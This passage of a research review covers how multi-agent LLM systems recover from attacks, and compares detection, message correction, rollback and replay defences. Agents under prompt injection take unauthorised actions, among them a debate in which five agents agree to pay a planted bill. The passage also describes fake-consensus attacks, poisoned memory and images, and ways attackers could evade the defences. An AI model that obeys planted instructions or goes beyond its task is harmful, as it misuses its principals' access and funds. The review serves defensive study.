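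Nilayam and colleagues also varied the quality of the adversary's argument, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent effect. This seems to conflict with Amayuelas and colleagues' emphasis on persuasive skill, although agents can check a mathematical answer more easily than most claims. A confident wrong answer may be enough to mislead agents that tend to follow one another.

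Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, describe an attack that exploits this inclination to make a few compromised agents look like a large group that supports one wrong answer. They define a group's tolerance as the number of agents with correct answers minus the number with wrong ones. If one of six agents is compromised and the other five are correct, the tolerance is 5 − 1 = 4. But if the honest agents believe that five more agents support the wrong answer, it appears to them to be 5 − 6 = −1. Cui and Du report that the attack remained strong with only one sixth of the agents compromised, that its effect grew with more rounds, and that groups of different models did better at mathematics.

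Replacing a group member is already a mild intervention, and adding agents only to inspect messages or correct other agents is a stronger one.

### When a single agent does better than a group

Agents in a group can correct or mislead one another. Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks on single agents and groups, and found that debate helped protect answers. Planted documents changed about 82% of a single agent's correct answers and 60% of a group's. When the attack poisoned the descriptions that agents read to learn what a tool does, the rates were about 56% and 49%.

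Debate usually made unauthorised actions more common. The researchers planted instructions in files and emails that the agents had to read for office, travel and banking tasks. When the instructions asked for a forbidden file, unauthorised actions occurred in about 50% of single-agent runs and 96% of group runs. Debate made unauthorised actions less common when poisoned tool descriptions asked the agent to change something without permission. Single agents then took unauthorised actions on all 100 tasks, and groups on 58.

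One banking task was only to update an address. The planted text directed the agents to an ordinary bill that contained payment instructions. An agent working alone read the bill, updated the address and stopped. In the group of five, two agents at first recommended paying the bill. After one round of debate, all five recommended it, including one that had correctly limited the task to the address. The orchestrator then transferred 98.70.

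In this case of infection by debate, a minority persuaded the majority. One plausible reason is that the group had to settle on one answer in the film example but could take several actions here. A group that accepts *Endgame* has to give up *Avatar*, but a group can update an address and also pay a bill, so agents can support the wrong action without abandoning a correct view. A later round could have changed the agents' minds about the bill, but it could not have reversed the payment.

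### Ordinary mistakes and planted ones

Groups also lose correct answers when nobody attacks them. In the mathematics tests by Nilayam and colleagues, three honest Llama agents lost a shared correct answer on 13.6% of problems, compared with 30.8% when one of the three was compromised. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 8.7% and 9.1%, so the adversary seemed to make almost no difference. On a set of science problems, though, it raised GPT-4.1's rate from 0.4% to 7.3%. These comparisons may understate the harm an adversary does, because the clean groups had three honest agents that could make a mistake and the attacked groups had only two.

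Similar totals can also hide many changes in individual answers. When Nilayam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's math answers, 78 were right in the clean group and wrong in the attacked group, and another 78 were the reverse. Some of these changes are random variation between runs. In other cases, the adversary apparently kept honest agents from talking themselves out of a correct answer.

How often agents correct ordinary mistakes without help varies widely. The published rates imply that the three honest Llama agents corrected only 2% or 3% of their wrong answers in the first round of revision, while GPT-4.1 agents corrected about a fifth. With an honest gpt-oss-120b in the group, the Llama agents corrected about half. These rates can't be used to predict recovery from attacks. No agent is committed to defending an ordinary mistake, and another agent may well not share it. An attacker can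 choose an error that the others are likely to accept and have a compromised agent repeat it in every round.

Planted errors can also be harder to notice, and agents that cannot find the source of an error have little reason to reconsider it. In a separate check, Hu and colleagues asked Luna to point out anything inconsistent in the material that had misled it. Luna identified the planted sentence in 7.5% of the medical cases and 8.8% of the code cases.

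An evaluation of recovery needs clean runs and attacked runs, each with and without the recovery method. Attacked runs without the method show how many attacks the agents survive on their own, and clean runs with it show how much harm needless intervention does.

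## How can corrupted agents and messages be repaired?

The mildest interventions leave every agent in place and only reduce a suspected agent's influence, while the most invasive rerun much of the task. More invasive interventions can remove more of the attacker's influence, but they need better information about what went wrong and waste more good work when the alarm is false.

### Lowering an agent's weight

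A system that combines several answers can give less weight to unreliable agents. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, starting at a default such as 0.5. After each query, the system grades the team's final answer, from −1 for a misleading one to 1 for a good one, and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. It then updates every score:

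new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × grade)

The learning rate, η, controls the speed of the change. With η = 0.2, an agent responsible for half of a thoroughly bad answer would drop from 0.5 to 0.45, and would fall below 0.25 after the seventh such answer.

Estimating the contributions is the hard part. If the agents work separately, the system can use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the change in the grade from adding one agent's answer to each possible combination of the others. If the agents talk to each other, removing one would change what the others write, so a judging model estimates the contributions from the conversation. To produce an answer, the system can give a coordinating model the scores and the agents' answers. Alternatively, it can convert the answers into numerical representations of their meaning, take the weighted average and choose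 the answer closest to it.

In the main tests, three of five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The agents were small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), and GPT-4o mini judged their contributions. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised a Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. But in a series of comparisons on that benchmark, a plain majority vote did better still, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to errors in judging contributions. When they replaced the judge with Llama 3.2 3B, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy fell by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini judged too poorly for the scores to help. The researchers acknowledge that if a stronger judge is available, it might be better to have it do the task instead of the team.

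Credibility scoring would help little in the supplier run. The searcher probably has a good record, so its false claim about supplier A would arrive with a high score. The agents also form a pipeline, so there are no competing answers to weigh. Lowering the writer's score after the alarm at step 9 would leave the claim in all four contexts, the note in shared memory and the email in the manager's inbox.

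### Correcting messages in transit

A system can also repair messages as agents exchange them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before the next agent reads it. The Challenger is an addition to each agent's instructions that tells the agent to question the work it receives.

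The study made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Systems in which work passes in one direction lost the most, 23.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 for systems with a higher-level agent that compares several versions. One of the vulnerable systems was Self-collaboration, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester write programs. It solved these percentages of 164 programming problems:

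| Condition | No correction | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The faulty coder reduced the score by 32.9 points, and the two corrections together regained 31.7 of them, which gives the paper's headline figure of 96.4%. That figure is based on the problems the corrections rescued minus any they spoiled, so it is not the recovery rate *r*. On clean runs (top row), the Challenger alone lowered the score by 1.6 points, so its disruption rate *d* was at least 1.6/76.2, or 2.1%. The true rate could be higher, since newly solved problems would offset some of the spoiled ones.

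Programming is a favorable case for correction because other agents can run the code, and Self-collaboration uses a compiler to do so. Correction was much less reliable when Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, compared the Inspector and the Challenger with their own method. In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents solving mathematics problems under attack, the agents succeeded on 75.0% of tasks with no defence, 61.7% with the Inspector and 58.3% with the Challenger. The same pattern appeared in all four communication layouts they tested, probably because a model that checks difficult mathematics without a way to verify it sometimes replaces right answers with wrong ones.

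In the supplier run, the effect of an Inspector would depend on when it joined. An Inspector between the searcher and the analyst might have looked up supplier A's certificate and removed the claim before step 4. Then only the searcher's context would hold the poisoned page, and there would be no false note or email. An Inspector that joined after the alarm could correct the writer's next message, but everything the agents had already read, saved or sent would remain.

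### Cutting an agent's links

If a system can identify suspicious agents but cannot correct their messages, it can block the messages. After each round of conversation, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the group as a graph, with agents as points and their messages as links, and converts the text of the messages into numbers. A graph neural network, which combines information about each point with information about its neighbors, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. In the next round, the system deletes the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

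The tests used groups of agents in which some spread misinformation, had poisoned memories or received malicious tool results. The study's attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so it also counts ordinary mistakes. In a star layout, where agents communicate through a central one, the shares on a set of commonsense questions were:

| Model | Before the agents communicated, % | After three rounds, no defence, % | After three rounds, G-Safeguard, % |
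|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.1 | 48.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.6 | 41.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.9 | 55.6 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.0 | 56.9 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7 | 74.4 | 29.1 |

The defence prevented nearly all of the spread, but the groups ended roughly where they began. On some other question sets the share fell below its starting level, probably because the honest agents corrected some ordinary mistakes once the attackers could no longer reach them. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, malicious tool results did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts. In the star layout, for example, the share was 16.7% without G-Safeguard and 25.0% with it.

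G-Safeguard must be trained on labelled examples of attacks. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses only normal conversations. It adds random noise to the numerical representations of some normal replies, treats those as attacks, and trains a model to separate them from the rest. In use, BlindGuard cuts the links of the three agents that least resemble the group.

BlindGuard was usually less accurate than G-Safeguard when the attacks resembled G-Safeguard's training examples. In a chain of agents answering commonsense questions, G-Safeguard reduced the share of corrupted agents from 42.3% to 19.3%, and BlindGuard reduced it to 23.7%. BlindGuard did better when Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and then poisoned the agents' memories. In the chain, G-Safeguard then left 19.0% of agents corrupted, and BlindGuard left 9.0%.

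BlindGuard always flags three agents, which makes these results look better because every test had exactly three compromised agents. Each time it missed a compromised agent, it cut off an honest one instead. In a run with no attack, it would cut off three honest agents, and its alarm precision would be zero.

Cutting links only contains the corruption, even with a perfect detector, because honest agents keep what they have already absorbed. Wang and colleagues note that some agents have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) let attackers take part in one round, then compared a defence against the attackers alone with one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate with the attacker-only defence was 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for tool attacks.

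Suppose the system in the supplier run traces the problem to the searcher at step 9 and cuts the searcher's outgoing links. The other three agents still have the false claim, so they can finish the report without the searcher, and the report will recommend supplier B. If the system cuts off the writer instead, it blocks the false report but also prevents a correct one, since no other agent has the job of writing it. The note and the email remain in both cases.

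### Replacing compromised agents and correcting infected ones

INFA-Guard treats attackers and infected agents differently. For each agent, it estimates the probability that the attacker has compromised it and the probability that other agents have infected it. The estimates use the agent's latest reply, the change since its previous reply and the average of all its replies so far. Infection travels along links between agents, so an infected agent must have a neighbor that is compromised or infected. If the detector reports an infected agent with no such neighbor, INFA-Guard either clears that agent or rechecks its neighbors.

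The system then replaces each compromised agent with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, including its model, role, memory and tools. It keeps the infected agents but has a language model remove malicious content from their latest replies. The links between agents stay the same, and the next round starts from the corrected messages.

With GPT-4o mini agents in random layouts, INFA-Guard reduced the share of corrupted agents from 67.5% to 2.1% for tool attacks; the share was 13.1% with G-Safeguard. For poisoned memory, INFA-Guard reduced the share from 38.3% to 6.1%, and it was 18.0% with G-Safeguard. On grade-school mathematics, the share was 6.7% with either method. INFA-Guard used only 7.2% more input tokens and 9.3% more output tokens (tokens are the units of text that a model processes).

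Repair of infected agents is still shallow. INFA-Guard edits an agent's latest message but not the context that led to it, so the attacker's message may still be in that context in the next round. Zhou and colleagues expect infected agents to recover as correct information comes to dominate the conversation. This is plausible when most of the group is healthy, but it relies on the agents' ability to change their minds, which was often poor in the debates studied by Amayuelas and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

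INFA-Guard also makes no replacement when no healthy agent is left to copy. It counts an agent as compromised if the attacker has tampered with its instructions, memory or tools, so the searcher in the supplier run would qualify because of the poisoned page. But by step 9 all four agents have taken up the claim, which leaves no healthy agent to copy. Even if the writer were still healthy, a copy of it would be a poor substitute for the searcher because it would have the writer's role and tools. Copying works better in groups whose members all answer the same question. The system could still clean the latest replies, including the report in progress, but the note in shared memory could bring the claim back.

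### Tracing the source and replaying what followed

PropGuard, the method of Yan and colleagues, looks for the place where the corruption entered, repairs it and reruns whatever depended on it. It works on a graph with one point for each agent in each round. Links connect an agent to its own next state and to the agents that used its messages. The method has five stages:

1. A small model reads only the agents' replies and gives each point a risk score.
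2. Starting from the riskiest points, an inspecting model (different from the Inspector of Huang and colleagues) moves through the graph. It can see the messages, memory and tool results at nearby points, and at each move it either adds a point to the suspicious region or stops.
3. A language model examines each point in that region. It decides whether the point is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself.
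4. Harmful points with no harmful predecessor count as sources. The system repairs each according to its type, for example by suppressing an instruction, cleaning a memory entry or generating a tool result again.
5. The system replays everything downstream of the sources in its original order.

The researchers trained the inspecting model on simulated attacks in which they knew the true path of the corruption. They rewarded it more the more closely its chosen region matched that path, with a small penalty for each point it added. The model needed to see more than replies. When the researchers removed the other information, the share of corrupted agents after repair rose from 7.3% to 23.0% for tool attacks and from 7.7% to 25.7% for poisoned memory.

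Another test replaced repair and replay with simple pruning and kept the rest of the method. The share of tasks that ended well fell from 83.3% to 76.7% for commonsense questions, from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% for poisoned memory. These percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per setting, so the differences are probably only four to six tasks each. But the share fell in all three settings, and this is the most direct evidence in these studies that repairing a run does more good than containing the attack.

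PropGuard also did well against the other policies. These are the percentages of tasks that ended well in a chain of GPT-4o mini agents:

| Defence | Commonsense questions | Mathematics | Tool attacks | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Challenger | 60.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 71.7 |
| Inspector | 51.7 | 61.7 | 85.0 | 68.3 |
| G-Safeguard | 75.0 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 88.3 |
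| INFA-Guard | 71.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| PropGuard | 75.0 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 93.3 |

On the commonsense questions, PropGuard left fewer corrupted agents than G-Safeguard (16.0% against 26.7%) but saved no more tasks. Against tool attacks, AgentSafe, a preventive defence that restricts which agents may send data and write to memory, did slightly better than PropGuard, at 96.7%, leaving little to recover.

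The ranking of the other methods is less certain because it depends on who ran the tests. In random layouts, INFA-Guard protected 98.3% of tasks from tool attacks in its developers' experiments and 85.0% in those of Yan and colleagues. The two teams used the same model and source of attacks, but their results without a defence also differed.

In the supplier run, PropGuard should identify the searcher's reading of the poisoned page at step 3 as the source. The system would keep steps 1 and 2, obtain a new result for step 3 without the page and replay steps 4 to 9. The analyst would have to work out the delivery costs again at step 5, because its state there follows from its state at step 4. This resembles a rollback to the checkpoint after step 2, except that the system finds where to restart by tracing the path of the corruption. Choosing a checkpoint when that path is uncertain is a separate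 problem.

Even here, replay leaves traces of the original run. It produces a new note at step 7, but the old one stays in shared memory unless the system also deletes what the original steps wrote, which can be difficult. Replaying step 8 would send the manager a second email that contradicts the first, which might be useful if the email were labeled as a correction.

### Spreading a cure between agents

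Tracing every infection separately takes a lot of work in a large population of agents. Cowpox, a defense that Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead spreads a repair through the agents' own conversations. It is designed for agents that read both images and text and retrieve images from a stored collection as they converse. In an attack that Gu, Zheng and colleagues described in *Agent Smith* (2024), a malicious image passes from one agent's collection to another's and changes the behavior of each agent that retrieves it. Cowpox creates a harmless "cure" that agents retrieve in preference to the malicious image. As the cure spreads, it protects healthy agents and restores infected ones.

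A simple epidemic equation, which Gu and colleagues used for their attack, shows what a cure has to achieve. Suppose that agents form random pairs in each round, with one asking a question and the other answering, and that infection passes only from the questioner to the answerer. Let *p* be the infected share of agents, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy answerer, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round. Then

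d*p*/d*t* = β*p*(1 − *p*)/2 − γ*p*

The first term is the rate of new infections, halved because a healthy agent is the answerer only half the time. The second is the rate of recovery. When *p* is small, infections grow at a rate of about β/2 − γ, so the infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

For example, if β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the infection settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75% of the agents. Raising γ to 0.3 reduces this to 25%, and at 0.4 or above the infection disappears. With γ = 0.5, an infection that had reached 10% of the agents would fall below 1% within about 23 rounds. These values are illustrative, not measurements of Cowpox.

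A constant γ understates how well a spreading cure can work, since recovery becomes more likely as more agents carry the cure. If the cure always beats the malicious image in retrieval and no agent loses it, it eventually reaches every agent, and the infection must disappear whatever the value of β. Both conditions are hard to meet, though, and changing what agents retrieve does not undo the actions they took while infected. In the supplier run, a corrected notice about the certificate could spread to all four agents, who would then retrieve it instead of the false claim, but the draft, the old note and the email would still need attention.

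### Costs and false alarms

The policies differ in what they waste when the alarm is wrong:

| Policy | What the system must know | What it restores | Main cost | What a false alarm destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scoring | How good each answer was and who shaped it | The balance of influence in later answers | Two calls to a judging model per round | Some of an honest agent's influence, until it earns it back |
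| Inspector and Challenger | Which messages are wrong and what they should say | The message, before delivery | Checks on every message | Correct content in that message |
| G-Safeguard and BlindGuard | Which agents are suspicious | Nothing; they limit further spread | Training a detector and running it each round | An honest agent's contribution to later rounds |
| INFA-Guard | Which agents are compromised and which are infected | Group membership and the latest replies | 7% to 9% more tokens, plus training | An honest agent's role, memory and tools, or a good reply |
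| PropGuard | The source and everything that depends on it | The source and the later steps | Search, diagnosis and repeated work | Good work after the supposed source, which the replay may not reproduce |
| Cowpox | What the malicious content is and how agents retrieve it | What infected agents retrieve | Making a cure that wins retrieval | Useful content that the cure displaces |

Whether acting on an alarm justifies any of these losses depends on how often alarms are correct. The main results for G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard come from attacked groups, so they provide little evidence of how much these defenses harm clean runs. Only the study of the Inspector and Challenger reports scores for both clean and attacked runs.

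The results may also apply less to current systems because the models tested are old. GPT-4o mini, the most common model in these tests, dates from 2024, as do GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5, which Huang and colleagues used, is older. The newest attacked agents used Qwen3 models from 2025. If newer agents resist more attacks without help, as they did in Liu and colleagues' debates, fewer runs will need repair, but a repair method could still introduce errors into the runs that don't need it.

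### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in these evaluations mostly came from standard collections or from agents instructed to mislead, and did not adapt to the defence. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that their adversaries became easier to influence after several rounds, and that more capable ones might escape detection.

An attacker who knew about credibility scoring could behave well until its agent had a high score, then mislead the group once on an important query. With η = 0.2, even an agent wholly responsible for the worst possible answer would lose only a fifth of its score. An Inspector can also be corrupted, because it is a language model that reads the attacker's text. Huang and colleagues found that a misleading comment in a program could lead all six of their systems to accept faulty code. PropGuard's diagnosis has the same weakness, because the model that looks for corruption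 has to read the corrupted text.

Detectors that look for unusual agents are easier to fool as an infection spreads. BlindGuard scores each agent by how much it differs from the group average, so if most agents repeat the same false claim, an agent that still rejects it stands out. An attacker could try to defeat Cowpox by making a new malicious image that agents retrieve over the cure. If that worked, the defenders would need another cure.

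## How far back should a system roll?

An alarm shows that a run has gone wrong, but not when. Detectors usually react to something the attack has already caused, so the latest checkpoint may contain the corruption. If the attacker's content enters at step *c* and the alarm comes at step *a*, a clean checkpoint is at least *a* − *c* + 1 steps back. In the supplier run, that is 9 − 3 + 1 = 7 steps. A system that saves a checkpoint after every step but keeps only the last five would have no clean checkpoint to restore.

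Suppose instead that the system keeps every checkpoint, and that each one covers all four agents' contexts and the shared memory. It could then return to the end of step 8, 5 or 2:

| Return to the end of | Depth *h* | Good work kept | Corruption kept | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | 1 | Searches, price lists, delivery costs | The page, draft, approval and note; all four agents infected | The opening of the report |
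| Step 5 | 4 | Searches, price lists, delivery costs | The page and draft; searcher and analyst infected | The review, the note and the writer's work |
| Step 2 | 7 | Searches, price lists | None | The delivery costs and everything that rested on the page |

Returning to step 8 is almost useless, because the writer would start the same report again from the same context. Returning to step 5 gives the checker a second chance to catch the false claim. It might succeed, since model outputs vary between calls, but it would have no new evidence against the draft. Only returning to step 2 removes the attacker's influence, and the only good work it discards is the delivery costs. None of these rollbacks can unsend the email, and after a return to step 5 or 2, the writer would have no record of sending it.

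### Rules for choosing a depth

An obvious rule is to go back to just before the first mistake. Chen and Li (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback*, applied it to a single model solving a problem in steps, called thoughts. After each new thought, the model checks the whole chain for errors. If it finds any, the method returns to the thought before the earliest bad one, adds the error analysis to the prompt and starts a new path. It also keeps the old path and chooses among the solutions at the end by weighted vote. In one example, GPT-4 priced a card game at $3.87, found an error in its second step, went back to the first and reached the correct price of $15.48. Chen and Li report that their method raised GPT-4's score on a set of difficult mathematics problems 9% above the best earlier result.

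In the supplier run, this rule works only if the error analysis identifies step 3 as bad. But the searcher did nothing odd at step 3; it read a page and reported what was there. If the analysis first finds fault with the analyst's draft, the system returns to the end of step 3, with the poisoned page still in the searcher's context. Keeping the old path is also risky under attack, because the corrupted path is included in the vote.

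Thought Rollback limits how many times it can return to the same thought. Once it reaches the limit, it returns to the next earliest bad thought, which makes the rollback shallower. This prevents endless loops over an ordinary error, but if the searcher keeps finding the same poisoned page, the rollback should get deeper. Thought Rollback would instead start returning to step 3 after enough returns to step 2.

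GT-MCP, the context controller of Jamshidi and colleagues, chooses the depth *h*, up to a set maximum, that minimises

risk(*h*) + λ*h*

Here risk(*h*) is an estimate of how vulnerable the graph of accepted claims was at that checkpoint, and λ is a penalty for each checkpoint undone. The choice can depend heavily on λ. In this example the risk values are invented, and the lowest total in each column is in bold:

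| Return to the end of | *h* | Estimated risk | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.12 | Total, λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.02 | **1.10** |
| Step 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.65 | **0.93** | 1.25 |
| Step 2 | 7 | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.99 | 1.55 |

With these values, the controller returns to step 2 if λ is below 0.10, to step 5 if it is between 0.10 and 0.15, and to step 8 if it is higher. The risk estimates rank the checkpoints correctly in all three cases, yet in two of them the controller returns to a corrupted checkpoint. Jamshidi and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the shallowest checkpoint that reduces risk sufficiently, but the formula sets no maximum risk for a checkpoint. The penalty is also the same for every discarded step, so a return to step 2 incurs a penalty of 7λ even though only one of the seven steps contained work worth keeping.

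After restoring the checkpoint, GT-MCP adds back later material that was not quarantined and has support in the graph. This could restore the delivery costs after a return to step 2, but it could also restore the false claim, because the published algorithm checks for support in the pre-rollback graph. By step 9 the claim has appeared in a draft, an approval and a note. If these give it enough support to avoid quarantine, the controller will add it back to the clean checkpoint. The two recoveries in the evaluation cannot show whether this happens.

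*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires a rollback to remove the fault, rather than weighing that against other factors. In its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a language model first picks the part of the run that probably contains the decisive error. It then compares short summaries of the checkpoints there, rules out any that still contain the cause of the failure, and chooses the latest one left. In the supplier run, this rule leads to step 2 if the diagnosis is correct, however much work would be lost. If the model wrongly concluded that the checker was careless, step 5 would look acceptable.

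Yu and colleagues tested the selection method on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, using DeepSeek-V3. The two-stage search completed 76.75% of tasks. It did better than restarting from the beginning or choosing a checkpoint in a single stage, and it needed fewer steps and rollbacks than either.

### Searching for the corrupted item

A system that can find the malicious content may not need to roll everything back. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) find the spreading malicious images that Cowpox also targets. Each agent in their tests has an album of ten images and discards the oldest when a new one arrives.

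The defence has an agent simulate conversations between several invented personas before it talks to other agents. The attacker has designed the malicious image so that agents retrieve it whatever the topic. If the personas keep retrieving the same image and their conversations sound alike, the system treats the agent as infected. It then compares the simulation with the previous one to estimate how old the infection is. A large change suggests that the image has just arrived, so the system deletes the latest entry from the album and from the chat history. This deletion takes the same amount of computation however large the album is (*O*(1)).

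A small change suggests an older infection, which could be anywhere in the album. The system then tests the album, splits it in half and tests each half. It keeps any half that seems clean and continues splitting the other until the suspicious group has three images or fewer, then deletes that group. For one malicious image among *m*, the number of tests grows with log *m*. An album of ten needs five tests and an album of 1,000 about 19. Each test requires new simulated conversations, so this is much slower than deleting the latest entry. If there were several malicious images, the system would have to search more halves. The search also deletes some harmless images, one or two in an album of ten, because the last group contains two or three images.

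Ma and colleagues compared their method with two cruder rollbacks on 1,000 agents, 80% of which had one or two malicious images. Their method removed 97.7% of the malicious images and kept 80.6% of the good ones. Deleting an infected agent's whole album removed about as many malicious images but far more good ones. Deleting the newest half of the album removed only 51.7% of the malicious images, about as many as deleting a random half would. A fixed rollback depth works poorly when infections vary in age.

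With this defence, at most 5.47% of the agents ever became infected in the main tests, while with Cowpox nearly all of them did at some point. The defence wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of clean agents, and 12% to 15% of its alarms were false. Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the agents in the test that measured these errors were infected, but their published rates are consistent only with 30%. If 70% is correct, a much smaller share of the alarms would have been false.

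The diagnosis would not work in the supplier run, because a false claim about a certificate does not make an agent repeat itself on every topic. Halving would still be useful with a better test. Once the poisoned page is in the searcher's context, every later checkpoint contains it, so the system could test a checkpoint from the middle of the run and then search only the half where the page first appears. With a clean start and checkpoints after steps 1 to 8, it would need at most four tests to find the last clean state.

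### What a rollback carries forward

A complete rollback also erases what the agents learned from the failed attempt, so they may fail again in the same way. In the supplier run, the searcher would probably find the poisoned page a second time. Thought Rollback deals with this by carrying its error analysis into the new path. Similarly, two systems from 2026 restore the environment that an agent has acted on but keep a lesson from the failed attempt.

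*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about what failed and what to try next. The system restores the files and context from that checkpoint, then adds the new note and any notes from earlier rewinds.

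They tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met, and the run ended in failure if that was the same one five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, the results were:

| Version | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2 |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8 |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9 |
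| Without restoring the context | 65.9 |
| Without the note | 51.2 |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewind. If the system rewinds the context but not the files, the agent has no record of changes that are still in its workspace. Without the note, it can keep repeating the same mistake until it runs out of attempts.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and continued each one in two ways from the same state. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that carried on.

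RIR is stricter about what may survive a rollback. Its memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current state, which the rollback has changed. For example, if an agent found a key before the rollback, the memory may record where the key was, but not that the agent has it. Yu and colleagues add that if the rollback has undone an action, anything the agent observed because of that action needs checking again.

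On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, agents completed 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with the memory alone, and 76.8% with both. Averaged over three benchmarks, RIR beat the best competing method by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents using GA-Rollback, a competing method that rolled back about three times as often as RIR, completed only 53.5% of the ScienceWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V3, well below the result with no recovery. Rolling back too often or to the wrong place can therefore substantially reduce task completion, even without an attack.

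All of these results concern ordinary failures, such as a bad plan, a deleted file or a wrong calculation. Under attack, the lesson may repeat the attacker's claim, because the model that writes it has just read the corrupted trajectory. After step 9, a reasonable-looking lesson from the supplier run would be "supplier A has no safety certificate, so don't spend time on its prices". The system would then restore a clean checkpoint and add the false claim to it, this time as advice from its own records.

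RIR's safeguards might not stop this. They remove statements that the rollback has made out of date, but the claim about supplier A was false from the beginning. Reading a page does not change it, so RIR could keep the claim as a reusable fact about the environment. A safer lesson would name the source to avoid without repeating what it said. But an attacker who can make a good source look malicious could then have it excluded from every later attempt.

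None of the three studies that carry a lesson across a rollback tests that lesson against an attacker. The closest experiment is in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), which examines a defence that writes and stores its own security rules after observing a harmful trajectory. The attacker never writes to the defence's memory, but a real attack leads the defence to store a rule that stops that attack and also goes on blocking legitimate work. The experiment does not involve rollback, but it shows that a system can learn a harmful lesson from an attack it has correctly recognised.

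### Restart or selective rollback?

Restarting the whole run avoids having to choose how far to roll back. Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with agents that restarted after each failure and kept notes on their earlier attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the restarting agents completed 70.8% of tasks, agents that carried on from where they were completed 78.7%, and AgentRewind completed 83.1%.

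Restarting lost useful work in one of the engineering tasks. An agent had to repair part of Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. The agent that carried on made the repairs but ran the cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It could not recreate them exactly and met 9 of the 10 requirements. The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its repairs. After 26 restarts, it met 8 requirements. AgentRewind made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it and met all 10.

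A restart is more attractive after an attack, because the system does not have to work out when the corruption began. In the supplier run, a restart would repeat only two more steps than a return to step 2. In a run of several hundred steps, it could discard days of good work. As with any rollback, the system must also exclude the poisoned page and delete the old note.

Selective rollback keeps whatever does not depend on the corrupted content, including work done after the corruption began. The system needs provenance records to do this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, recommends that multi-agent systems record which agent introduced a claim and which agents verified it, reused it or passed it on. If the record also covered the inputs to each calculation, the system could repair the supplier run's draft, approval, note and report and keep the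 delivery costs. Ding and colleagues describe a design that would help by grouping an agent's tool calls into a transaction and tracking what each call affects, so that the system can undo a half-finished task cleanly.

Unrecorded dependencies make a selective rollback look more complete than it is. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures a rollback's completeness by counting only the affected items that the system has discovered. If the record omits the link to the note, the system will find the draft, the approval and the report, repair all three and score 100%, even though the false claim is still in shared memory.

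Summaries are a likely place for such links to disappear. In the experiments in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), filtering memories by origin failed when a summary had already dropped the source's level of authority. If the checker's note contains only "avoid supplier A", a search for everything derived from the page will not find it.

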